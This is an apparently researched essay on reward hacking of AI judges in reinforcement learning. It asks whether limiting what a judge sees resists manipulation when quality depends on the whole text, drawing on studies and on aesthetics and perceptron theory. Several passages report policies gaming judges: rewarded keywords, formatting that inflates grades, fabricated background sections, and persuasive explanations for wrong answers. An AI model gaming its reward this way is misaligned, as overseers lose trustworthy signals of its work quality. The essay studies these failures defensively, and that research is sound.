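# Whether limiting what an AI judge sees can prevent manipulation when quality depends on the whole output

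## AI judges, reward hacking and limits on what a judge sees

Developers of language models often train one model, the policy, with grades from another, the judge. The judge reads the policy's outputs and returns a score or a verdict for each, which the training process uses as a reward. A judge costs far less than a human grader and can handle answers that a simple program cannot compare. But it also makes mistakes, and training pushes the score up whether or not the work improves. When a policy raises the judge's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to track, researchers call it reward hacking.

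One defence against manipulation is to show the judge less of the output. A restriction is any fixed rule that turns the full output into a smaller or altered view, which is all the judge receives. For a sum, the rule might keep the final number and drop the working, so that confident prose cannot make a wrong number more persuasive. This suits arithmetic because the final number alone determines whether the answer is correct. An essay or a piece of advice has no obvious equivalent, since its quality seems to depend on the whole text, so it is much harder to say whether the defence can work there.

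### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning, in this setting, is a cycle of attempts, scores and small adjustments. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describe a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the judge gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

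advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards in the group + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge accepts one. That answer has an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven have about −0.35 each. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.35. If it accepts all eight, the group has no effect on the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. The formula doesn't account for why the judge accepted an answer, so it reinforces an accepted wrong answer as strongly as an accepted right one.

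Training can find a judge's mistakes even if the policy doesn't set out to cheat. The policy's answers vary, and occasionally one contains a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. The update makes that pattern slightly more common, so it is rewarded more often. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this account to predict which patterns would take hold. They multiplied how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and called the product the pattern's exposure. In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, that gives about 3.3 undeserved rewards a step. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.6% of answers. The first pattern took hold by step 60, and the second never did.

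Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the policy exploited a flaw in 12. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Every case arose on hard questions, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group and so carries a large advantage. The policy was small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and hardly ever produced the patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning beforehand. Control runs without the planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

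The kind of mistake therefore matters more than the number of mistakes. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing a particular keyword. The policy learned to write the keyword, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy can learn to trigger an error only if the error depends on what the policy writes.

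### Restriction where the answer stands apart

Limiting what a judge sees is meant to remove text that a policy could write to make the judge err. It works best when the output contains a short answer, such as a number, that can be checked without the rest. Mathematics prompts usually tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. A program extracts this answer, and the judge or a second program compares it with a reference answer. The judge does not see the working, including its tone and any claims of certainty.

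Limiting what a judge sees is common enough that papers tend to mention it only in passing. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, but withholds the model's reasoning to avoid bias. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further for questions about images. A language model reads the response and extracts a value of a set type, such as a time or the coordinates of a point. A fixed program then compares that value with a target that the extracting model is not given, so the model cannot copy the target instead of finding the value. They also rule out having the model report "yes, the response is correct" and the program merely check for the yes, because the result would still depend on the model's opinion.

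Yu and colleagues tested these limits on responses that deserved no credit. The system wrongly credited 18.0% of responses built to attack it, compared with 22.4% without the limits on what the models could see. For responses that never stated a final answer, the figures were 11.5% and 15.7%. The limits didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary responses (95.0% with them, 94.6% without). They helped somewhat, but 18% is still a high rate of successful attacks. The extracting model reads the whole response, so a response can mislead it as it could mislead any judge.

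### A judge that answers first

Even in arithmetic, a judge's verdicts can drift far from the truth when it reads a candidate answer together with its working and has nothing to check them against. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model with four billion parameters answered grade-school word problems and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Training made the accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question. Zhou measured true accuracy separately, by exact comparison with the official answers, which neither the judge nor the training process used. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at 0.20.

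The wrong answers had become more persuasive. On a subset of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The newly persuasive answers were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with the error in the arithmetic, so a filter for padding or odd formatting would have missed them. When Zhou rewarded the exact comparison instead and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, which indicates that the judge's reward caused the inflation rather than the training method.

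The size of the gap depends partly on the set-up. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by telling the policy to skip its usual step-by-step reasoning. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is wrong 80% of the time can have a gap of up to 0.8, and the danger is greatest on tasks at the limit of a policy's ability. In a single run on related problems with reasoning switched on, the policy started at 84% accuracy and the gap was about 0.09.

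Several repairs failed, including a panel of judges from three model families. A judge told to work out the problem for itself before scoring still accepted 0.719 of the wrong answers on the 128-question subset. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the candidate's answer only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 0.012, although the judge was the same model and could see the candidate's answer throughout.

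The matching rule explains most of this. A judge that follows it accepts a wrong answer only when it reaches the same wrong answer itself, which cannot happen more often than the judge errs. This judge solved about 93% of the problems when working alone, so an independent judge should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The rate of 0.719 is about ten times that limit, so the judge that "worked it out" must have been taking its answer from the candidate.

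Zhou also ran a version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate, and its answer was then compared with the candidate's final answer. This full restriction performed about as well, accepting roughly 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When blind solving was the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three repeated runs. Evidently, either hiding the working or having the judge commit to an answer first could provide the benefit. In both cases, persuasive prose could not sway the verdict, which depended only on whether two short answers agreed.

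This defence depends on the judge's own answer being correct. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested it on small programming tasks, repeatedly selecting the best-scoring programs instead of training. On one task, an ordinary judge gave high scores to faulty programs in 90 of 96 cases, and in 93 of 96 in a repeat run. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut both figures to zero. On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. Gozel also examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation toolkits and found 24 to which the defence could apply, none of which used it.

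### When a small input is still unsafe

Giving a judge less to read does not necessarily make it safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that a wide range of judges approved answers with almost no content. In one case, this happened during a training run and caused it to collapse.

The exposure experiments show how such text can get past a restriction that looks sound. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' runs normally received only the contents of the last box in the response, or its last 1,000 characters if it had no box. This fallback allows credit for a correct solution that lacks a box, but it also gives the policy control over what the judge sees. By leaving out the box, the policy can replace a number with a passage of its own prose. None of the planted patterns contained a box, so they all reached the judge word for word. In a separate check,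 the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer without a box. The policy was exploiting it by step 150, after the judge had wrongly accepted about 300 answers.

Such fallbacks are easy to write without much thought. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check the answers in a well-known benchmark, tells its extracting model to take the boxed expression if there is one and otherwise the final "numeric or declarative conclusion". This is harmless in a one-off check of fixed responses, but in a training reward it would let a sentence through where the designer expected a number.

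Every question in Lyu and colleagues' runs had a whole number as its answer, so they could have used a stricter rule. A parser, a program that reads text according to fixed rules, could accept only an integer in a box and give every other response zero. The policy could still choose which integer to write, but a bare integer would leave no room for flattery, claims of authority or messages to the judge. The hidden checker they used to measure true accuracy was close to this design. It applied a rule to compare only the last boxed answer with the reference. In a hand audit of 200 responses, it was right on 195 and wrongly rejected five correct answers because they had no box.

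Those five show that strict rules turn away good work, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the same on a larger scale. When the rule-based checkers it tested accepted a mathematical answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average the checkers recognised only 86% of correct answers. A language model fine-tuned as a judge recognised some of the answers they missed, and it looked like an improvement on a fixed set of responses. When it was used in training, however, its rewards diverged from true quality after about 450 steps. The rewards from a different model judge, which gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, stayed in line with true quality to the end. The type of judge can therefore matter as well as what it sees.

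The strict rules also have loopholes. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. But to exploit this, a policy has to come within one of the right answer, which takes most of the work of solving the problem. Exploiting a judge that reads free text may take no work at all. An integer is safer because a policy can do almost nothing to it that will change the verdict, except make it correct. Its length matters little, since a nearly empty free-text answer can be even shorter.

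All of these successes depend on a final answer that can be extracted and compared. Zhou says the commit-first defence requires an answer that can be matched exactly, and leaves open-ended outputs to future work. Gozel excluded three of the toolkits' judges because they grade subjective tasks, for which committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning. Researchers already train policies against judges of open-ended writing. In one such run, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge's rewards rose quickly, but a stronger judge found only limited improvement. A similar restriction for essays, stories or advice would need something to extract in place of the boxed answer, and it is unclear what that could be.

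## What it means for a quality to depend on the whole output

Coherence, narrative arc, strength of argument and helpfulness seem to depend on the whole output, unlike the correctness of a boxed numerical answer, but "depend on the whole output" can describe several different situations. A quality may be the sum of scores for separate parts. It may depend on relations between parts that are far apart. It may be determined only by all the parts together, so that no single part carries any information about it. Or it may depend on something outside the output, such as who asked for it and why.

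### Sums of local scores

Divide an output x into parts x₁ to xₙ, such as sentences or paragraphs. A quality Q is a sum of local scores if there are scoring rules s₁ to sₙ, each of which reads only its own part, such that for every possible output

Q(x) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ)

For a yes-or-no quality, the sum of the local scores only has to exceed a fixed threshold exactly when the answer is yes. A quality is holistic if no choice of scoring rules achieves this. An essay's length and its number of misspelt words are both sums of local scores, with words as the parts, so neither is holistic. Whether a quality is holistic depends on how the output is divided. If the whole essay counts as one part, no quality is holistic, so the term is useful only when the parts are small compared with the output.

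If a quality is a sum of local scores, replacing one part with another changes the total by the same amount whatever surrounds it. For example, a story might open with a man setting out two cups of tea, as he does every morning, and end with the news that his wife died years ago. The ending changes what the second cup meant, and removing that cup might lower a reader's score from 8 out of 10 to 4. If the ending instead reveals that the man has always lived alone and likes it, the second cup is a loose end, and removing it might raise the score from 2 to 4. The effect of removing the cup then depends on the ending, so the story's quality is not a sum of local scores.

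The second cup raises the score by four points with one ending and lowers it by two with the other, so no fixed score for the opening can be right for both. Even a scorer who only had to rank the versions would fail, because two cups must rank above one with the first ending and below one with the second.

Philosophers call a related idea organic unity. G. E. Moore, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example was a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that the two together have great value, though an object that nobody perceives has little or none and awareness of other things is often worth little. Moore held that each part keeps exactly the value it had alone and that the extra value belongs to the whole. He rejected the view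 that a part has no meaning apart from its whole, which he called self-contradictory and blamed on Hegel's influence. In Moore's terms, the ending makes the story better without adding value to the sentence about the two cups.

Some philosophers doubt that organic unities exist. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the question with the example of a life, which on the simplest view is worth the sum of the values of its days. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, partly through a long discussion of one supposed example, pleasure at another person's misfortune. This dispute concerns intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself. The test above requires only a reader's ratings, so a quality of a text can be holistic even if Moore was wrong about value.

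### Relations between distant parts

Aristotle wrote in *Poetics* that moving or removing any incident in a unified plot leaves the whole "disjointed and disturbed", and that an incident whose absence would make no visible difference does not belong. He thought the worst plots were episodic, with incidents that follow one another without probability or necessity. He particularly admired recognition, a change from ignorance to knowledge, when it coincides with a reversal of fortune. For example, when Oedipus learns who his parents were, the discovery changes the meaning of what he has done.

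Reordering the parts of an output helps show whether a quality depends on the whole. If the quality were a sum of scores given to each part by the same rule, reordering would not change it. But a recognition scene moved to the start of a tragedy loses its effect, because nothing has happened yet for it to overturn. Removing a part does not by itself show that a quality depends on the whole, since removal can lower an ordinary sum too.

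An argument can fail in a similar way. Suppose that paragraph 2 says every law has a lawmaker, meaning laws that people enact. Paragraph 9 says that the planets obey laws, meaning regularities in nature, and concludes that these too must have a lawmaker. Either paragraph may look faultless alone. The word causes no trouble if both paragraphs use it in the same sense, whichever sense that is. Write e for the enacted sense and r for the regularity, and suppose that separate scores for the two paragraphs could detect the fault with a threshold t. Then:

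- s₂(e) + s₉(e) > t and s₂(r) + s₉(r) > t, because the senses match
- s₂(e) + s₉(r) ≤ t and s₂(r) + s₉(e) ≤ t, because they differ

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four scores total more than 2t, but adding the two in the second line shows that they total at most 2t. No scores can satisfy both lines, so consistency of meaning is holistic. A judge that sees only these two paragraphs side by side can still check consistency.

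*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) defines a measure of how much of a figure on a grid a test has to see at once to detect a given property. The order of a property is the smallest number k for which the property can be detected by running many tests that each look at no more than k points, then comparing a weighted sum of the results with a threshold. A property that can be detected by adding up scores for single points has order 1. Whether two points match has order 2, because no weighted sum of single-point tests can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

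A property that sounds global can have a low order. A solid figure is convex (has no dents or holes) if the midpoint between any two of its points is also in the figure. Tests that each look at three points can check this, so the order is at most 3. Continuity in a story may be similar, since a judge could compare passages in pairs to find a character who acts after dying. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Forty paragraphs contain 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and a designer may not know in advance which of them matter.

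A quality can depend on the whole output and still be easy to compute. Minsky and Papert considered a grid with three regions, A, B and C. Whether A contains more marked points than C has order 1, meaning that a weighted sum of tests that each look at one point can decide it. The same is true of whether B contains more than C. But the order of the combined property, that both A and B contain more than C, grows without limit as the grid grows. A single weighted sum of small tests therefore cannot compute it on large grids, but two separate sums joined by an "and" can do so easily.

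### A property of every part, stated in one bit

The extreme case of a quality that depends on the whole output is whether a string contains an even number of ones. Suppose a string has 100 digits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A reader who has seen 99 of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, because it depends on the unseen digit.

Minsky and Papert proved that the order of this property equals the length of the string, so at least one test must look at every digit. Rearranging the digits does not change whether the number of ones is even, so we can average the weights over all rearrangements. The total then depends only on the number of ones. If no test looks at more than k digits, the total is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. It must cross the threshold each time the number of ones rises by one, so it crosses 100 times between 0 and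 100. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be 100.

Whether a string contains an even number of 1s depends on every bit, but the answer takes only one bit to state. A program can compute it by reading the string from left to right, storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. A judge that receives only the program's final stored bit can assess evenness and learns nothing else about the string. That bit is a sufficient view, meaning a view that always differs between two outputs of different quality. A quality can depend on the whole output and still take little information to state, so a judge does not necessarily need to see the whole output to assess it.

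Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, is a less artificial example. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) shows that a machine that decides by adding up evidence from many tests cannot recognise connectedness if each test sees only a small region. The proof uses a long figure in which a change at either end alone joins the pieces, but changes at both ends separate them again. The arithmetic is the same as for the two senses of "law". Larger tests do not solve the problem, because connectedness has no finite order, meaning that no fixed limit on the number of squares each test sees is enough for grids of every size. But a machine that traces the figure's boundaries step by step needs very little memory, about 40 squares of memory tape for a grid of a million squares.

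Something still has to read the whole string or figure to produce the answer. A few lines of code can do this for evenness, and the writer of the string can influence the bit only by changing whether the count is even. Nobody has comparable code for narrative arc. But prose is easier to judge from a part than the string is, since a reader who has seen one chapter usually has some idea whether the novel is good.

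### When quality depends on the reader

Whether advice is good can depend on who is asking. Putting spare savings into a broad fund of shares and leaving them there for twenty years may suit someone with a steady income and cash in reserve, but it is bad advice for someone who needs the money next spring to buy a house. The output is the same in both cases, so a score based only on the output can't be right for both people, even if the judge reads all of it.

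Here quality is a function Q(x, r) of the output x and the reader's circumstances r. With r fixed, quality may depend on the output as a whole or simply be the sum of the qualities of its parts. Because quality also depends on r, a judge of helpfulness needs to see the request, and sometimes more. For example, if someone asking about their savings hasn't mentioned that they plan to buy a house, the best reply may be to ask when they will need the money.

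Ratings of fiction also depend partly on the reader. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 340,000 reviews of 600 recent novels and grouped the aspects that readers mentioned under eight headings. Five concern the book (plot, characters, writing, setting and themes), and three concern the reader's experience (emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations). Plot and characters influenced overall ratings the most of the five, but all three aspects of the reader's experience also mattered. Some readers were stricter than others, so Yang and Jin rescaled each person's ratings before training a model on them.

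### Whether a description can replace the work

One bit is enough to record whether a story is moving, just as it is enough to record whether a count is even. It is harder to find a rule that produces the bit, or a short description from which a judge could work it out. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) gives reasons to think that no such rule exists for many qualities of art. Sibley thought people need taste to apply words such as "unified", "balanced", "moving" and "tightly-knit". These qualities depend on features that anyone can point out, such as pale colours or a regular metre, but no list of such features guarantees the quality. Regular metre and rhyme can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

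Sibley allowed some exceptions. A description can rule a quality out; for example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. In narrow cases a rule may work, as when thinner glass is more delicate. He also imagined a person without taste who worked out rules by observation and often gave the right verdict. Sibley argued that this person would only be guessing, and that a slight change in the object could ruin the calculation at any time. His claim is therefore that a description can't guarantee that a quality is present, though it might still predict quality most of the time. That could be good enough for assessing a fixed set of stories but not for training, which tends to find the cases that a rule gets wrong.

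The philosopher Richard Wollheim made a broader claim in 1980, known as the acquaintance principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), he held that judgments of aesthetic value require first-hand experience of the object, and that people can pass them on only "within very narrow limits". The idea goes back at least to Kant, who wrote in 1790 that if someone did not find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it would not force their inner agreement. If Wollheim was right, a judge that received only a description of a story could not properly assess the story's beauty.

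Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, considers the objection that an adequate judgment could rest on a description or a surrogate such as a photograph. He holds that even a perfect description would not let someone judge how valuable it is to experience the work. Other critics point to conceptual art, in which the idea may matter more than the physical object. Sauchelli (2023) replies that a properly qualified version of the principle survives these examples.

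Aristotle had more confidence in what a retelling can preserve. He thought a plot like that of Oedipus should move someone who only hears the story and doesn't see it performed. He also compared plot to the chalk outline of a portrait, which he thought gives more pleasure than beautiful colours applied at random. On this view, a judge could assess much of what matters in a tragedy without seeing it staged, and perhaps without reading its exact words.

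Part of the disagreement is about what the principle means. Hopkins finds it ambiguous between two rather different positions, and Tooming (2026) calls its interpretation highly contentious. If a "judgment" is an act of appreciation, the principle is true almost by definition, because a report cannot supply the experience. But a judge in training needs only to reach the right verdict, and this reading leaves open whether a description could be enough for that. If the principle instead means that nobody can know from a description whether a work is good, it is a serious objection to restricting what the judge sees, but this claim is much more disputed.

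Either way, it covers only aesthetic value, so it gives no reason to doubt that a judge could find the two senses of "law" in an accurate outline of the argument. The usual concession about surrogates is also less useful for texts than for paintings. A photograph can replace a painting because it preserves the arrangement of shapes and colours, but the closest equivalent for a story is a copy of the text, which would not limit what the judge sees.

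### How far raters agree

Agreement between human raters is the usual evidence that a quality is stable enough for a judge to track. People can agree about a quality that depends on the whole output. For example, whether a binary string has an even number of 1s depends on every digit, yet everyone who counts correctly gets the same answer. But people sometimes agree less about qualities that depend on the whole of a text.

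In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and had language models fill the gaps. Two people then independently rated 300 of the results on five qualities. Cohen's kappa measures the raters' agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level that chance would produce. Kappa was 0.717 for coherence, which here meant how smoothly the new text joined the text on either side. It was lowest, at 0.490, for narrative consistency, which meant preserving the story's timeline, characters, tone and causes.

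Both figures measure agreement between the two people. The model that Hossain and colleagues used as a judge showed no similar weakness on narrative consistency. Its scores correlated with the two people's scores at 0.648 and 0.571, about as strongly as on any other quality. But these are rank correlations, which reflect only whether two raters put the results in a similar order, while kappa also falls when one rater is consistently stricter. The correlations therefore do not show that the model agreed with the two people better than they agreed with each other.

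The way people read also affects how much they agree. In *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023), trained raters assessed the coherence of 500 short stories, averaging 6.5 sentences, by two methods. In the holistic method, a rater read the whole story and scored it from 0 to 100. In the incremental method, the rater saw one new sentence at a time, judged whether it was coherent with the earlier ones, gave reasons if it was not, and scored the whole story at the end. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.694 for the holistic scores and 0.827 for the incremental ones. Two other measures of agreement also rose, from 0.804 to 0.968 and from 0.66 to 0.86.

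This does not make coherence a sum of local scores, because the incremental raters could see all the earlier sentences and still gave a final score for the whole. Their results do suggest that counting faults can come close. The number of faults they marked correlated at −0.89 with the final score, although marking the faults first probably influenced the scores. Agreement was lower on whether a sentence was relevant to the title or the story (0.69) than on whether it connected properly with the sentences before it (0.87).

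Higher agreement also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. The incremental method tended to give less coherent stories higher scores than the holistic one did. Maimon and Tsarfaty suggest that raters who examined every sentence tried harder to make sense of the text, but this doesn't establish which method was more accurate.

Results for other qualities vary widely. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which people agreed well about the psychological depth of stories (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation between models' scores and people's averaged only 0.51. In another study, agreement among experts was only 0.41, and three models' scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores.

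*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in simulated consultations for medical students. People's agreement about the coherence of 12 dialogues was −0.04, no better than chance. On a checklist-style assessment, a model's agreement with people was 0.41 over 67 dialogues, and 0.85 when the researchers left out exercises that involved analysing documents. Twelve dialogues are too few to show how much people disagree about coherence in general. But when people disagree this much, it is hard to show that a judge's score has risen while the quality has not, because there is no reliable measure of quality to compare the score with.

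## What counts as manipulating a judge

Manipulating a judge means changing an output so that its score rises while its quality stays the same or falls. If J(x) is the judge's score for an output x, Q(x) is its quality and x′ is the changed version, the change is manipulation when

J(x′) > J(x) and Q(x′) ≤ Q(x)

This definition is causal because it depends on how the change affects the score and the quality, not on who made the change or why. It also suggests testing for manipulation by changing one feature of an output, holding its quality fixed, and checking whether the score changes.

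### Changing one feature at a time

It isn't enough to compare outputs that have a feature with outputs that lack it. Suppose that the negative reviews in a collection also contain more typing errors. A judge that penalises only the errors will then seem to dislike negative reviews. To avoid this, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature as the average, over many prompts, of

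(score of a response with the feature) − (score of the same response without it)

where the two versions are identical in every other respect.

Such pairs are hard to produce. When Reber and colleagues told a language model to reverse the sentiment of a response and change nothing else, it tended to correct typing errors as well. They therefore have the model rewrite twice, making a negative review positive and then negative again, and compare the two rewrites. Neither contains the original errors, so the corrections cancel out. They prove that this gives the right average if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. The second condition resembles the additivity that holistic qualities lack. If the judge's response to a small change depends on the rest of the text, the proof no longer applies.

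A feature's effect on the score counts as manipulation only if the feature adds nothing to the quality of the response. Reber and colleagues, for example, include helpfulness among the features they study, and a judge ought to reward it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a stricter test that rewrites two responses, removing a surface feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A judge that follows the feature will then choose the worse response.

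### Persuasion and ordinary mistakes

In everyday use, "manipulation" implies a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers usually contrast it with coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree about what it is. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Others define it as trickery, as when Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. Still others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. None of these accounts covers every case, and nagging, for example, is neither hidden nor deceptive.

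The account of manipulation as trickery seems to best fit a policy that wins undeserved scores. But a well-known version of that account requires an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be. Training involves no such attempt because it reinforces whatever the judge rewards.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* drops the requirement that a manipulator intend to mislead. He argues that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose a method for its power to reveal reasons to the other person. This definition fits training well, but it may be too broad. Klenk says that a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, but does not care about the environment at all, is manipulating voters. By the same standard, a policy that learned to write sound arguments only because they scored well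 would be manipulating the judge. The causal definition would not count this as manipulation, because the policy's essays would have improved.

Honest persuasion gives the judge a good reason for a higher score. Often that reason is an improvement to the output, such as evidence added to an essay. But a true explanation can also help a judge see that an answer is right without making the answer more correct. The causal definition would count the explanation as manipulation if applied to that case alone. Looking at right and wrong answers together helps, because explanations that inform a judge should help it tell the two apart.

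Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran this comparison on questions about images, including charts and medical scans. They kept each answer fixed and varied only the explanation that came with it. Without explanations, 14 judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones on average. With plain explanations, the figures fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. To find out whether the judges had become more lenient or more discerning, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

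- discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)
- strictness = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Strictness fell by 0.39 on average, while discrimination did not clearly change. The explanations had made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Because the judges also accepted more right answers, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem.

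Deliberate persuasion worked no better on average than plain explanation. Cai and colleagues generated arguments with 41 persuasion techniques, which lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for plain explanations. Threats, the technique closest to pressure, lowered it by 15.2 points in one version of the test, and arguments packed with information lowered it by 14.4. Generic text that didn't support the particular answer made the judges slightly stricter.

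The same figures help separate manipulation from ordinary error. The judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers when no explanation was attached, so explanations cannot have caused those mistakes. Only the 12.7-point increase when explanations were added fits the definition of manipulation.

### Channels, from a few characters to the whole text

A channel is a feature of the judge's input that can be used to manipulate the judge. Some channels involve more of the text than others, which affects how easily a restriction could remove them without damaging the work. If the judge also reads an agent's written reasoning, that reasoning can contain any of these channels.

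Short local triggers involve the least text. They may be only a few characters or a stock phrase, such as the nearly empty answers that many judges approved in tests by Zhao and colleagues. A designer who knows about a trigger can often delete it without changing anything else.

Tone and layout run through the whole text, but a writer can change them without changing any of its claims. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across this form of manipulation by accident while comparing 16 training runs. In one run, a small model learned to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o as a judge that had the reference answers and long grading instructions. After about 400 steps, the model's scores rose abruptly. On 150 questions from a separate test, the judge marked 31.3% of its responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had begun to use headings, bullet points,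 bold type and long structured sections. Five repeat gradings all gave between 32% and 34%, so the judge's mistakes were consistent.

Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to responses from the original model, before this training, without changing the answers. The share judged correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su thinks the trained model had already found the layout that the judge favoured most, but the evidence for this is mixed. The trained model's responses gained 10 points when GPT-4o reformatted them and lost 1.3 when a different model did. Since language models did all the reformatting, slight changes in content may also explain part of the original model's rise. Su later replaced the grading instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem again.

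An output can also make claims about itself, for example that experts have checked it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of surface cue on seven judges that scored responses from 1 to 10. Only one favourable cue, a statement that the response had been carefully revised, clearly raised scores. With one small judge, it added about 0.8 points on average across nine sets of questions. A more scholarly tone added less than 0.2, and a note that most reviewers liked the response lowered its score by almost 0.5. Favourable cues had the least effect on GPT-4.1, which also had the smallest average shift in either direction. These results are mildly reassuring, but the researchers chose the cues in advance, and training may find others.

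Invented content is harder to remove, because it looks like part of the work. It includes false facts, made-up sources and plausible explanations for wrong answers. In Su's anomalous run, 55% of responses to one set of questions contained a section of fabricated background. Removing the formatting would leave those fabrications in place, and a judge without outside information might be unable to recognise them.

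Framing can involve every sentence. A writer can select, order and describe true facts so that they favour one conclusion. *Framing Matters* (2026) tests whether models' decisions change when the facts stay the same but the values, time horizon or vividness of the description differ. In one of its examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". It is debatable whether the facts stay the same in this example, since the second description leaves out the word "harmful".

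Models do not always respond to framing. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional narratives hardly affected models' decisions in institutional cases governed by rules, with effects roughly 100 times smaller than those typically reported for people. It also notes that a narrative may contain implicit evidence, which makes a fair test difficult. The rules in these cases specify which facts matter, but no comparable rules exist for a short story, so the result may not apply to a judge of fiction.

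Sometimes there is no neutral framing to use as a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first.

### When presentation is part of the quality

The test for manipulation requires a change that doesn't affect quality. But for many holistic qualities, the features that seem most open to manipulation, such as clarity and emphasis, are also part of what the judge should assess. For example, a rewrite might move an essay's discussion of a serious objection from the opening paragraph to a brief passage near the end, while keeping every claim. One reader may think the essay is now better focused, while another thinks it hides its main weakness. If the judge's score rises, they will disagree about whether the increase is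 deserved or the result of manipulation.

Research proposals should be an easier case, because an idea seems separate from its wording. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding words, grand claims or confidence. Others changed the substance by removing support, adding logical flaws or adding useful information. Judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The researchers measured sensitivity to style as the average size of the difference in score between a restyled version and a simple paraphrase.

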